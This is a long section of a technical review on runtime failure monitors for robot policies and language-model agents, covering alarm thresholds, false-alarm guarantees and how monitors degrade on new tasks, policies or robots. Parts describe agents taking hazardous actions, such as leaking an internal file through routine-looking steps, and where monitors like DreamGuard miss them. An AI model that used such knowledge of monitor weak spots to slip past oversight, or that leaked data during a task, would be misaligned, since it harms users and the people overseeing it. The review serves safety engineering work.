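In the simplest version, a builder collects 19 successful runs that weren't used to train the monitor, notes the highest score in each, and sets the alarm level at the highest of the 19. If the next run also succeeds and nothing sets it apart from the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score. The new run then has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of triggering a false alarm.

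For n calibration runs and a target false alarm rate α, the alarm threshold is the k-th smallest of the runs' peak scores, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and a 5% target, k is 95. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than n, so no threshold can guarantee a 5% false alarm rate. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration in its real-robot tests, too few to guarantee a rate below about 7%.

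A single level treats every moment alike, although scores often rise during a difficult grasp even when the run goes well. Functional conformal prediction, which *SAFE* uses, lets the level change over the run. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, build it as follows:

1. They line up the successful runs in time, for example by the share of a typical run that has passed.
2. They use about 30% of the runs to compute the mean score at each moment, μ<sub>t</sub>.
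3. From the same runs they compute a bandwidth m<sub>t</sub>, the largest distance from the mean at that moment once they have set aside the most extreme runs.
4. For each of the other runs, they find the moment when the score rose furthest above the mean, measured in bandwidths: R = max<sub>t</sub> (s<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>t</sub>) ÷ m<sub>t</sub>.
5. They find the value q that a share 1 − α of these runs stayed below, and set the alarm level at δ<sub>t</sub> = μ<sub>t</sub> + q × m<sub>t</sub>.

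Suppose successful runs have an average score of 0.20 and a bandwidth of 0.05 while the robot reaches for a cup, and an average score of 0.50 and a bandwidth of 0.20 while it grasps the cup. If q is 1.5, the alarm level is 0.275 during the reach and 0.80 during the grasp. A score of 0.60 would stop the robot during the reach but not during the grasp.

The fourth step uses each run's worst moment because one crossing is enough to stop the robot. A builder might instead set a separate level for each moment, which 5% of successful runs exceed. If a run had 100 such moments and the crossings were independent, 99% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. Real scores change slowly, so fewer would, but Liu and colleagues still found that separate levels made detection less accurate. With the policy OpenVLA, their image-based detector had a balanced accuracy of 62% with separate levels, compared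 with 74% with the whole-run method.

### What the guarantee promises

The 5% guarantee depends on the new run and the calibration runs being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. This assumption is reasonable if the same robot keeps doing the same mix of tasks in the same room, but it fails if the owner buys new cups, updates the robot's policy or asks for a new kind of task.

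Even when the condition holds, 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs that the builder might have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance (0.9<sup>19</sup>) that all of them score below the level that 10% of successful runs exceed. The monitor's false alarm rate would then be above 10%, and the builder could not tell from those 19 runs.

The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures. A purely random score would keep its false-alarm rate at 5% but catch only about 5% of failures.

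Combining two monitors weakens the guarantee on false alarms. If each has a false alarm rate of at most α and either can stop the robot, the combined rate can reach 2α. In one test of ReAP's two scores with OpenVLA, Liu and colleagues set each threshold for a target rate of 15%. One score flagged 14 of 75 successful runs, the other flagged 13, and together they flagged 21, or 28%. A builder who wants at most 5% overall can set each threshold for 2.5%, but calibration then takes at least 39 successful runs instead of 19.

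A monitor can also meet its target for the average false alarm rate and still be useless on one task. Suppose a robot does 20 tasks equally often, and its monitor flags every successful run of shirt folding but no successful runs of the other 19 tasks. The average false alarm rate is 5%, as promised, but someone who bought the robot mainly to fold shirts would get an alarm every time it folded one correctly.

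Setting a separate level for each task fixes this, but the builder then needs 19 successful runs of each task, or 380 for all 20 tasks. Setting one level for each of four groups of five tasks takes only 76 runs, but a group could average 5% false alarms while one of its tasks has a rate of 25%. Neither approach covers a task that has no successful runs.

### Carrying a threshold to new tasks

*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold on seen tasks and applies it to unseen ones, which it acknowledges the guarantee doesn't cover. In its results from one split of the tasks, the false alarm rate stayed close to the target in two of the five combinations of policy and test, OpenVLA on LIBERO and π0 on SimplerEnv. The rate was higher in the other three, including the real Franka arm. None of the older scores stayed close to the target in all five either.

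Software agents have the same problem. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that scores each action before an agent carries it out. They set its alarm levels on safe trajectories from SafetyDrift, a set of tasks in which risk builds up over several steps, and reused those levels on three other benchmarks. The false alarm rate was 3.7% on new SafetyDrift trajectories but 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on the other benchmarks. A company that relied on the 3.7% figure might find false alarms stopping its agents up to eight times as often as expected.

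Conformal thresholds can miss their targets even on seen tasks. Across the 14 ways of dividing a set of simulated tasks in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, they met their false alarm targets in 57% to 71% of cases on seen tasks, compared with at most 21% on unseen tasks, as mentioned above. Chance could explain the misses on seen tasks, since even a threshold that is right on average should produce too many false alarms in nearly half of small tests, but it can't explain the drop to 21% on unseen tasks.

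Timing is part of the trouble. If an unfamiliar object slows a robot to half its usual speed, a time-varying level compares the robot while it is still reaching with past runs in which it was already grasping. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant level for this reason. A constant level removes the need to align runs, but it can't be tightened during quiet phases, and it doesn't restore the guarantee.

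### Corrections and their cost

One correction is to calibrate on deliberately altered runs, as in SAFECAST, which also retrains the monitor on them. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested recalibration and retraining separately and found that most of the improvement in F1 came from retraining. On their real robot with π0, new thresholds alone raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45, while retraining alone raised it to 0.58. With π0-FAST, new thresholds left F1 at 0.75, and retraining raised it to 0.81. They don't claim that altered runs are exchangeable with real ones, so the method makes a bad threshold less likely but doesn't guarantee a good one. It also requires someone to run the robot again under each kind of alteration.

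Collecting successful runs of the new task restores the guarantee but can't improve the monitor's score. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on seven LIBERO tasks and set its alarm levels using runs of the other three. Its balanced accuracy on those three tasks was 68%, compared with 77% when its training included all ten. Under the same conditions, SAFE-MLP reached 65% and random network distillation 66%, so all three monitors made many errors even with thresholds set on the new tasks.

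A method called Learn-then-Test limits both missed failures and false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* applies it to the monitor VLA-TuG by trying 181 possible alarm levels. For each level, a statistical test checks whether the calibration results would be very unlikely if the true error rates exceeded the builder's limits, and the method keeps only levels that pass for both kinds of error. It has at most a 10% chance of accepting a level that breaks a limit, provided that new runs resemble the calibration runs.

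If no level passes, the method gives none. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 divisions for most targets. When the method did give a level, false alarms on unseen tasks stayed within the limit in 40% to 86% of cases. That is much better than 21%, but the comparison favours Learn-then-Test because it leaves out the hard cases where the method gave no level.

The method's main drawback is the amount of data it needs. Each calibration set held 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures, with the start of each failure marked. A vision-language model marked the starts for about a cent per failed run, but the robot still had to fail about a hundred times for each set. The real-robot experiment had too few successful runs to use the method.

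### When danger is rare

The GR00T 2 example showed that a smaller share of alarms is right when failures are rarer. In general, if π is the share of runs that fail, the probability that an alarm is right is

π × share of failures caught ÷ (π × share of failures caught + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

Because Learn-then-Test limits both error rates, it also gives a minimum for this probability. For VLA-TuG the minimum was between 58% and 71%, depending on the target. But 58% of the runs in that dataset failed, so picking runs at random would also have been right 58% of the time. If the policy had failed in only 5% of runs, the same error limits would have given a minimum of about 9% at best, instead of 71%.

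Dangerous actions are usually much rarer than failed tasks. Suppose 1 action in 5,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 80% of dangerous actions while flagging 0.5% of safe ones. Among 100,000 actions, 20 are dangerous. The monitor raises 16 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct. A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 17 hours to find the 16 dangerous actions, and the monitor would miss the other 4.

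For half the alarms to be correct while the monitor still catches 16 dangerous actions, the builder would need to cut the false alarm rate to 0.016%, or one safe action in about 6,250. A conformal guarantee at that rate would need about 6,250 safe actions for calibration, and they would have to be exchangeable with future ones. An office might log that many tool calls in a few weeks, but a home robot that clears the table three times a day would need nearly six years of successful runs to guarantee the same rate per run.

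### Long runs that look like failures

A monitor could look excellent on LIBERO just by counting time, because failed runs last longer than successful ones. Suppose it adds 0.1 to its score at every step, successful runs end after 200 steps, and failed runs reach a 500-step limit. The final scores are then 20 for successes and 50 for failures, so the area under the curve is a perfect 1.

*SAFE* removes this advantage by comparing runs at equal lengths, and Tri-Info, a monitor designed to work across policies, cuts all runs to the length of the shortest success. In the example above, both kinds of run would then score 20 and the area would fall to 0.5. But the test then leaves out a mistake at step 300.

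Letting every run last the same amount of time avoids the cut. *SAFE* did this on SimplerEnv and on the Franka arm, where the robot kept running until time was up even if it had already finished. A monitor then has to handle the time after the task is finished. In two successful Franka runs shown in *SAFE*, the score stopped rising once the task was complete.

The paper describes the cut only for the comparison of areas under the curve, so its tests of the alarm level on LIBERO may still reward a monitor for tracking run length. ReAP's failed LIBERO runs all last 535 frames. A timer set just above the length of the longest successful run would catch nearly all of these failures with no false alarms on the successful runs, but usually long after the mistake. A time limit is a sensible backup on a real robot. In a test, comparing the monitor with a plain timer shows how much the monitor adds.

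### Strict thresholds and late alarms

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Suppose a mug starts to slip and the monitor's score climbs from 0.2 by 0.1 every second. A threshold of 0.5 triggers an alarm after three seconds, and a threshold of 0.8 triggers one after six. If the mug falls after four seconds, only the first alarm could have saved it, but an ordinary accuracy figure counts both as caught failures.

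Liu and colleagues measured this delay on LIBERO with OpenVLA. They had a vision-language model estimate when each failure began and compared that with the time of the first alarm. The table's last column gives the average gap, as a share of the whole run, for the failures each monitor caught. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | First alarm |
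|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 68% | 7% | 49% of the run too late |
| Random network distillation | 67% | 24% | 14% too late |
| SAFE-MLP | 49% | 12% | 5% too late |
| SAFE-LSTM | 16% | 11% | 10% early |
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8% early |

FIPER has the best balanced accuracy in the table, at 81%, but its average alarm came about half a run after the trouble started. ReAP warned before the failure began but flagged more than a quarter of successful runs. SAFE-LSTM also warned early, but it caught only about 12 of 75 failures.

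How a monitor is trained also affects when it raises alarms. For this comparison, Liu and colleagues replaced SAFE's usual labels for failed runs with ones that rise steadily from 0 to 1 over the run. This moved SAFE-MLP's average alarm from 93% of the way through a failed run to 64%, counting missed failures as 100%, but lowered its balanced accuracy from 80% to 69%. With its original labels, SAFE-MLP would have been more accurate than ReAP, which scored 77%, but would have raised alarms much later.

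Some alarms come too early to be a reaction to a mistake. *SAFE* reports that, with π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP predicted 40% of failures after the first time step, when the robot had barely moved. The monitor was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position. These warnings are still useful because the robot can decline the task or ask for help before touching anything.

Early detection is still weak on unseen tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* measures the share of failures caught before they began, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. VLA-TuG scored between 48% and 75% on seen tasks and between 26% and 48% on unseen ones, with the lowest score on the real robot. A monitor that flagged runs at random as they started would score 20%.

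### Scoring an action before it happens

A monitor can raise an alarm earlier by judging what the policy is about to do. ReAP, published in October 2026, combines a score for the robot's current state with a score for its predicted future. A detector estimates from the current camera images whether the robot is failing now. A predictor takes the detector's summary of those images and the policy's next planned movements, usually ten, and estimates what the summary will be after the robot makes them. The detector's final layer then scores this predicted summary. If a gripper is turning too far as it approaches a tin, the predicted summary may indicate a failure while the current image still looks normal.

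Liu and colleagues checked that the predictor uses the planned movements by swapping them for movements from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. In the OpenVLA test with 75 failures, the predictor caught 17 that the detector missed, and the detector caught 4 that the predictor missed. With π0, predicting 20 or 30 movements ahead gave slightly worse results than predicting 10, perhaps because prediction errors grow.

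On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. Each task had its own monitor. The predictor added about 14 milliseconds to each planning step. The alarms didn't stop the robot, so these trials didn't measure how many failures a timely stop would have prevented.

DreamGuard (August 2026) applies a similar idea to software agents. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file. DreamGuard uses a language model to turn the task, the agent's observations and its proposed action into numbers. A smaller recurrent network keeps a running summary of the trajectory and predicts how the proposed action would change it.

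The monitor uses this prediction to compute the risk that the proposed action is itself hazardous and the risk that the agent is heading towards a hazard. To train the monitor to estimate the second risk, Lin and colleagues set the target at 1 for the hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. The monitor blocks an action if the first risk is very high and holds it if a combination of both risks passes a separate threshold. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

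On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories, with an average lead of 3.6 steps. The two best rival monitors reached 87.1%. These percentages fit 26 out of 27 and 27 out of 31, so the monitors may not have been compared on the same trajectories. On ASSE-Security, where most hazards arise suddenly, DreamGuard's share fell to 34.8%. It flagged another 42% of unsafe trajectories at the hazardous step or later. An alarm at the hazardous step is still in time, because the check comes before the action.

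The share of early interventions is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, since a monitor that stopped every agent at its first step would score almost perfectly. Without its running summary, for example, DreamGuard intervened early in 61.7% of unsafe ASSE-Security trajectories, nearly twice the full system's share, but it also flagged 73.7% of the safe ones.

Lin and colleagues also let DreamGuard intervene while GPT-5.1 worked on 100 tasks. With DreamGuard, the system handled 35 of 48 unsafe cases safely and completed 47 of 52 harmless ones. With the next-best monitor, it handled 32 unsafe cases safely and completed the same number of harmless ones. Without a monitor, it handled 9 unsafe cases safely and completed 49 harmless ones. DreamGuard's alarm setting was α = 0.6, which nominally allows false alarms on 60% of safe trajectories. The small loss of harmless tasks is another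 sign that a nominal rate may be a poor guide to the actual rate on data other than those used to set it.

### Twenty milliseconds before failure

The monitor in *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) both raises an alarm and corrects the robot. It scores each planned movement on whether the target object is visible to the camera, whether the object looks like it did in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A small network weights these three criteria according to the current stage of the task. The monitor combines them into a safety score h, which is positive when the task still looks achievable.

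The monitor then estimates the lowest value that h will reach if the policy continues:

Q(now) = min(h(now), γ × Q(next step))

Here γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of distant steps. Suppose γ is 1 and the safety scores for the next four steps are 0.6, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. Q is −0.1 because the robot would lose the object at the third step, even though the scores add up to 1.2. When Q approaches zero, TAIL-Safe adjusts the planned movement in the direction that raises Q fastest.

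Learning Q requires many failed runs, so Ahmed and Begum built a digital copy of the workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy in it about 500 times per task, and roughly 40% of the runs failed. On 270 further simulated runs, the score separated good runs from bad with an area under the curve of 0.993, and the robot recovered every time. On a real Franka arm, people pushed the gripper off course during two picking tasks. The policy alone failed every time, but with TAIL-Safe it completed the task whenever recovery was possible.

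On their project page, Ahmed and Begum report that warnings come an average of about 20 milliseconds before failure. People take about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so no one could act on such a warning. Even an emergency stop might come too late, because an arm moving at 50 centimetres a second travels another centimetre in 20 milliseconds. TAIL-Safe can use the warning because its control loop runs 350 times a second, which allows about seven corrections before failure, and recovery took an average of 2.3 corrections.

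"Task-agnostic" in the paper's title refers to the three criteria. Each task still needs its own simulated runs, and a task without grasping, such as pouring, needs a different third criterion. The assurance applies only if objects stay within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their expected positions and remain visible. A generalist robot would exceed those limits with almost every new request.

### Matching the response to the warning

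ReAP's average lead of 8% of a run is about 43 frames, or roughly two seconds if the simulator runs at 20 frames a second. A robot could use that time to stop, discard its plan and make a new one. It could also query a fast judge such as RoboJev, which responds in about a quarter of a second, but GPT-4o in Sentinel would be too slow because it takes 14 seconds. A person could press a stop button in that time only if they were already watching.

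Stopping isn't always the safe choice. A robot holding a hot pan over a child should move the pan away rather than freeze, and someone has to design that movement beforehand. Knowing what kind of failure is coming would help the robot choose a response. VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, and its developers have demonstrated a few corrections, such as moving the gripper towards a mushroom it was about to miss, but they haven't measured how often such corrections work.

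Software agents usually have more time, because a file stays where it is while the agent waits. DreamGuard can hold an action until a slower model or a person has checked it, even if the warning comes only one step ahead. The reviewer's attention limits this approach, because with the 516 alarms per 100,000 actions in the earlier example, people might soon start approving held actions without reading them.

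A builder can therefore set a different alarm threshold for each response. Replanning a movement takes a robot less than a second, so a low threshold with many false alarms may be acceptable. Calling a person or cancelling a job is much more disruptive, so it needs a higher threshold. DreamGuard can hold or block an action, and it sets a stricter limit on false alarms for blocking.

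## Moving a monitor to another policy or robot

Each threshold in the last section applied to one version of one policy, and developers replace policies often. Physical Intelligence published π0 in 2024 and was at π0.7 by April 2026. Ai and colleagues compare π0.7 with two versions from in between, π0.5 and π0.6. A builder who has collected hundreds of failures to train a monitor would like to keep the monitor after such an update, or use it on a different robot.

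### Identical movements from different features

SAFE learns which values of a policy's internal features tend to accompany failure, but those values have meaning only within the network that computes them. Suppose a policy's last layer has two features, and a high value of the first usually means that the robot has dropped something. If an engineer swapped the two features, and also swapped the weights that turn them into movements, the robot would behave exactly as before, but the monitor would read the wrong feature.

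The same is true for any invertible matrix R. If a policy computes its movements as We, where e is the list of features and W the weights, then (WR⁻¹)(Re) gives the same movements. Training rewards good movements, so it doesn't favor keeping the old features in a new version of the policy. Further training from the old weights may change the features only a little. A network with a new design often has a different number of features, and then the old monitor can't run.

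Updating the policy therefore tests such a monitor as much as moving it to a new robot does, even if the robot's movements look the same after the update.

### Three signals from information theory

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring how a policy's features vary and depend on one another, instead of which values they take. Their monitor, published in June, treats control as a loop. The robot observes a state S<sub>t</sub>, takes an action A<sub>t</sub>, observes the next state S<sub>t+1</sub> and takes the next action A<sub>t+1</sub>. The monitor tracks three quantities over the last 30 steps:

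- **Spread of actions**, H(A<sub>t</sub>). This is the entropy of the actions, the same measure of scatter that FIPER applies to a policy's plans.
- **Dependence of each action on the last**, I(A<sub>t</sub>; A<sub>t+1</sub>) = H(A<sub>t+1</sub>) − H(A<sub>t+1</sub> | A<sub>t</sub>). This is the mutual information of consecutive actions, or how much knowing one action reduces the uncertainty about the next.
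- **Dependence of actions on observed change**, I(S<sub>t</sub>, S<sub>t+1</sub>; A<sub>t</sub>) = H(A<sub>t</sub>) − H(A<sub>t</sub> | S<sub>t</sub>, S<sub>t+1</sub>). This is how much someone could infer about the action from what the robot observed before and after it.

Suppose a robot reaches towards a high shelf by alternating two movements, up and right. The entropy of its actions is 1 bit. Each action fully determines the next, so the mutual information of consecutive actions is also 1 bit. Three kinds of failure would change the signals in different ways:

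- In a freeze, the arm stalls and repeats a single command. The entropy falls to 0. The dependence on the last action also falls to 0, because there is no uncertainty left to reduce.
- In a drift, the robot abandons its goal and moves erratically. If it chose at random among four directions, the entropy would rise to 2 bits and the dependence on the last action would fall to 0.
- In a phantom grasp, the robot acts as if it were holding an object that it never picked up. Lifting the arm no longer makes the object rise in the camera images, so the images give less information about the action, and the third signal falls.

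Yang and colleagues labelled 20 real examples of each kind and examined the signals around the moment of the alarm. Dependence on the last action fell in all three kinds of failure but held steady or rose in successful runs. The spread of actions fell sharply in freezes and rose sharply in drifts, and the third signal dropped in phantom grasps. Some change at that moment is unavoidable because these signals trigger the alarm, so the differences between the failures are more informative.

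Real features are continuous and far more numerous than four directions. The monitor first compresses the features for each state and each action to seven numbers, using a variational autoencoder related to the network in the stove-plug monitor. It then estimates the three signals from the distances between neighbouring points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the signals' absolute values mean little because a window contains only 29 samples, so the monitor uses only how the signals rise and fall. A small recurrent network for each signal estimates the probability of failure, and the monitor averages the three estimates. Each check takes at most about 5 milliseconds.

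In theory, mutual information suits this purpose well because it stays the same under any smooth, invertible transformation of the features e, such as Re. The entropy of a continuous quantity, by contrast, rises when the same movements produce features on a larger scale. Normalising the signals helps only if the scale stays the same after the move.

### From one policy to its successor

The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over ten points in each run, from 10% complete to the end. The last column shows STAC's plan-agreement score combined with the same kind of recurrent network that Tri-Info uses. ACT is a different type of policy, which the team trained only to put a cup on a plate.

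| Move | Tri-Info | SAFE | FAIL-Detect | FIPER | Plan agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of three settings) | 83% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 81% |
| π0 to π0.5, same simulated tasks | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| π0.5 in simulation to π0.5 on a real robot with a block | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| π0.5 in simulation to ACT on a real robot with a cup | 82% | Can't run | Can't run | Can't run | 76% |

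If a monitor stays on the policy it was trained on, a builder would have little reason to choose Tri-Info over SAFE. After the update from π0 to π0.5, SAFE, FAIL-Detect and FIPER all scored 50%, no better than chance. Yang and colleagues explain that features from a new policy make FAIL-Detect flag almost every run as abnormal. Tri-Info scored 90% after the update, about the same as the 89% it scored when trained on π0.5 itself.

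The team also tested a smaller update that changed only the training data. They fine-tuned one copy of π0.5 on 120 expert demonstrations and another on the same 120 plus 30 clumsy ones from untrained people. A monitor trained on runs of the first copy scored 72% on the second, compared with 73% for one trained on the second copy's own runs.

Yang and colleagues describe the move to the block task as a change of environment, but the robot also changed, from a simulated Franka arm to a real ALOHA arm. They had also fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of the new task. Tri-Info did better in the move to ACT, even though that move also changed the type of policy. The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a move will be, and the particular task and its failures may matter more.

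The evidence for Tri-Info covers few moves and few real runs. Two of the table's three moves start from the same source, π0.5 on LIBERO. The block task had 60 test runs and the cup task 120. Tri-Info's balanced accuracy was 71% (95% confidence interval 63% to 79%) at 60% of the way through the block runs.

### Which signals still work after a move

A signal that works well on the original policy can work badly on the next one. When each signal was used alone, the score for the spread of actions (entropy) fell from 87% to 60% after a move, while the score for dependence on the last action fell from 84% to 77%. The larger drop for entropy fits the theory, since it is the only one of the three signals that changes with the scale of the features.

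The three signals together scored 88% before a move and 87% after. Yang and colleagues had started with eight, which together scored 87% before but only 74% after. Four of the eight were almost perfectly correlated, so the extra signals added little information and gave the networks more ways to fit the original data. A builder who tested only on the original policy would see almost no difference between three signals and eight.

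The figures after a move are averages over only two of the three moves, to π0.5 in simulation and to ACT. They leave out the block task, where Tri-Info did worst. Tri-Info averaged 81% across all three moves.

Yang and colleagues also computed the signals from the executed commands and the robot's joint readings, without the policy's internal features. Before a move, accuracy was 88% either way. After a move, average accuracy was 87% with the internal features and 79% without them. The loss was larger for the real robot running ACT (82% to 73%) than for the update from π0 to π0.5 (91% to 86%).

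### What the new robot must supply

Tri-Info needs no labelled failures from the new policy, nor successful runs to set the alarm level, because it reuses the recurrent networks and threshold obtained from the old policy's runs. But a builder has to refit the compression step for each new combination of policy and tasks, using unlabelled recordings. Collecting them means running the new policy, and the full monitor can't work during those runs. The builder could use the version without internal features in the meantime, since it has no compression step to refit.

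The published test was also easier than live use in one respect, because Yang and colleagues fitted the compression step on all of the target's recordings, including the test runs. This step used no failure labels, but a monitor on a working robot can't be fitted on runs that haven't happened yet.

The compression step accounts for much of Tri-Info's advantage after the policy update from π0 to π0.5. When Yang and colleagues gave SAFE the same seven-number summaries, its score rose from 50% to 81%. A simple measure of the distances between nearby actions, computed from the same summaries, reached 87%. But on the move to ACT, SAFE reached only 58% and the distance measure stayed at 50%, so compression alone doesn't explain Tri-Info's score of 82%.

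SAFE's remaining errors on the real robots came largely from its alarm threshold. With the compressed features, its area under the ROC curve on the block task was 0.86, higher than Tri-Info's 0.81, although its balanced accuracy was only 53%. SAFE still tended to score failed runs higher than successful ones, but all the scores had shifted relative to the old threshold. Resetting the threshold with 19 successful runs on the new robot might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy.

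Tri-Info's nominal false alarm rate also poorly predicts its actual rate. The threshold was set on successful runs that had already been used to train the monitor, so Yang and colleagues treat the nominal rate as an adjustable setting, not a guarantee. In one test, a nominal rate of 10% led to alarms on about 42% of successful runs, and a nominal 1% led to alarms on about 9%. Setting a separate threshold for each moment probably contributed to this gap, as it did in the tests of ReAP.

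### Less successful moves

A monitor may transfer well from one policy to another but badly in the other direction. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) built a monitor around a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after the robot's next movements. The monitor uses camera images and planned actions, so it doesn't need access to the policy's internals. On a real robot arm that arranges toys and other objects, a monitor trained on the policy π0.5 scored 82% on another policy, ACT, but one trained on ACT scored 52% on π0.5, close to chance.

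They suggest that π0.5 recovers from mistakes that ACT doesn't. In a task that requires picking up a toy lion and then a banana, ACT may fail after missing the lion, while π0.5 may pick up the banana and then return for the lion. A monitor that has seen only ACT may treat this detour as a failure. The same problem could also arise in policy updates, which usually replace a weaker policy with a stronger one. A monitor can therefore depend on a policy's behaviour even if it never reads the policy's features.

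Foresight's best result after a move came when it was trained on π0-FAST and tested on OpenVLA in LIBERO. Its balanced accuracy was 90%, but its area under the ROC curve was only 0.64. With a constant alarm threshold, a balanced accuracy of 90% would imply an area of at least 0.80. Foresight's threshold varies over the run, so its alarms may partly depend on elapsed time, a familiar problem on LIBERO.

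ActProbe, the monitor that uses only planned movements, lost some accuracy on a new policy and much more on a new robot. Huang and colleagues trained it on GR00T and tested it on π0.5 in the same simulated kitchens. Its area under the curve for early detection ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across six groups of tasks. When trained on π0.5 itself, it averaged 0.70 on seen tasks and 0.74 on unseen ones.

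Huang and colleagues then moved ActProbe from GR00T on a simulated Franka arm to GR00T on a real Unitree humanoid with two new picking tasks. It judged 11 of 24 runs correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE-MLP and 1 for a plan-agreement score. They present this as successful transfer because ActProbe beat the other monitors, but tossing a coin would get 12 right on average. One likely cause of the poor result is that ActProbe measures the size of planned movements in the robot's own command units, which can differ between an arm and a humanoid. Tri-Info's results on real robots were much better, but its compression step had been fitted to recordings from those robots.

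A claim that a monitor works with any policy can also mean that the method does, not that a trained monitor does. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) call their framework policy-agnostic and use it on two robot arms. One reached for a door handle with a policy trained in simulation, and the other put an object in a bowl with the general-purpose policy Octo. The monitor compares each camera image with images from normal runs. But for each policy, the builder has to collect new normal runs, retrain the network that processes the images and set a new threshold. Zhang and colleagues likewise trained their world model's predictor and their detector separately for each real robot.

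### A new gripper on the same arm

Even a small change to the hardware can make a policy fail so often that the monitor's task changes. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) tested five VLAs on familiar tasks in simulation with different grippers. With the original gripper, the policies succeeded in 96 to 116 of 120 attempts. With any of three industrial grippers, none succeeded in more than 30.

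The cause of failures with the new gripper depended on the policy. When the old gripper was changed only to look like the new one, π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts and GR00T in 72. When the new gripper looked like the old one but kept its own shape and force, π0.5 succeeded in 35 attempts and GR00T in 29. A monitor trained on π0.5's failures with the new gripper might therefore learn to detect misread images but miss the physical problems that affect GR00T more.

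Hwang and colleagues also tested whether a policy's visual features could predict trouble before the robot moved, by comparing features of the first images before and after each hardware change. For the four policies with wrist cameras, larger shifts in these features tended to go with larger drops in success. But the method missed physical problems. The new gripper, when made to look like the old one, ruined GR00T's performance but shifted its wrist-camera features by only 0.002. A new arm shifted them by 0.004 without ruining performance.

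Some faults are easier to find with a few test movements than with a monitor. Turning the robot's base by 15 degrees cut π0.5's successes from 108 to 25 out of 120. Hwang and colleagues had the robot make six short movements and compared the results with those on the original robot. This measured the rotation to within about half a degree, and correcting the commands raised successes to 110.

A change in software settings can affect the monitor directly. π0.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts with its documented settings, under which it carries out 10 movements before planning again. It succeeded in 91% with the settings stored in the model's files, under which it carries out all 50 movements in each plan. With the stored settings, successive plans don't overlap, so a monitor that checks whether they agree would have nothing to compare.

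### Monitor upkeep after a policy update

If only the policy has changed, a builder can reuse many old recordings. The builder could run the recorded images through the new network, save its features, and retrain SAFE on the old failures without moving the robot. This helps only if the new policy fails in similar ways, which the toy-lion example gives reason to doubt. VLA-FAIL's feature distance would need refitting and recalibrating for each task. The ReAP detector from Liu and colleagues uses only camera images, so the change in features doesn't affect it, but a faster or slower policy could make its threshold wrong.

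The builder then has to check the monitor on the new policy. The monitor can record its alarms without stopping the robot while people judge whether each run succeeded. If 20 successful runs cause no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Checking for missed failures takes longer, because a good policy may need hundreds of attempts to produce enough failures. A company that updates its policy every few months might never finish measuring the monitor's miss rate on one version before the next arrives.

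## Monitoring language-model agents across domains, formats and rules

A monitor for software agents usually reads the trajectory as text, so replacing the agent's language model doesn't scramble the monitor's input the way a new robot policy scrambles SAFE's. But the monitor can still fail if the agent starts work in a new domain, its software records steps in a new format, or the company that runs it changes its rules. Most monitors that researchers have tested against such changes are guard models, which are language models trained to label requests, replies or trajectories as safe or unsafe.

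### A new domain

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four billion parameters to label a trajectory normal or anomalous and to identify the first bad step. The agent can then return to the point just before the mistake and try again.

The monitor covers three types of error. In a task failure, the agent reasons badly or makes a faulty tool call and doesn't complete the task. In an inefficient run, it completes the task but repeats steps or takes unnecessary ones. In an unwarranted continuation, it carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

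To produce examples, the team took successful trajectories from five domains: reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and robot-style tasks. They changed one step in each, usually in the middle. For example, they gave a tool the wrong parameters, inserted a pointless loop, or added a "task completed" message for the agent to ignore. A language model then wrote the rest of the trajectory so that it followed from the error. This produced 31,742 bad trajectories, each paired with its original. Because the team had inserted the errors, they knew where each one was. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the marked step 94.5% of the time.

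To test the monitor on a new domain, the team left the robot-style tasks out of training.

| Training | Detection on robot-style tasks (F1) | First bad step located |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 11.5% |
| The other four domains | 83.1 | 38.3% |
| All five domains | 83.8 | 52.5% |

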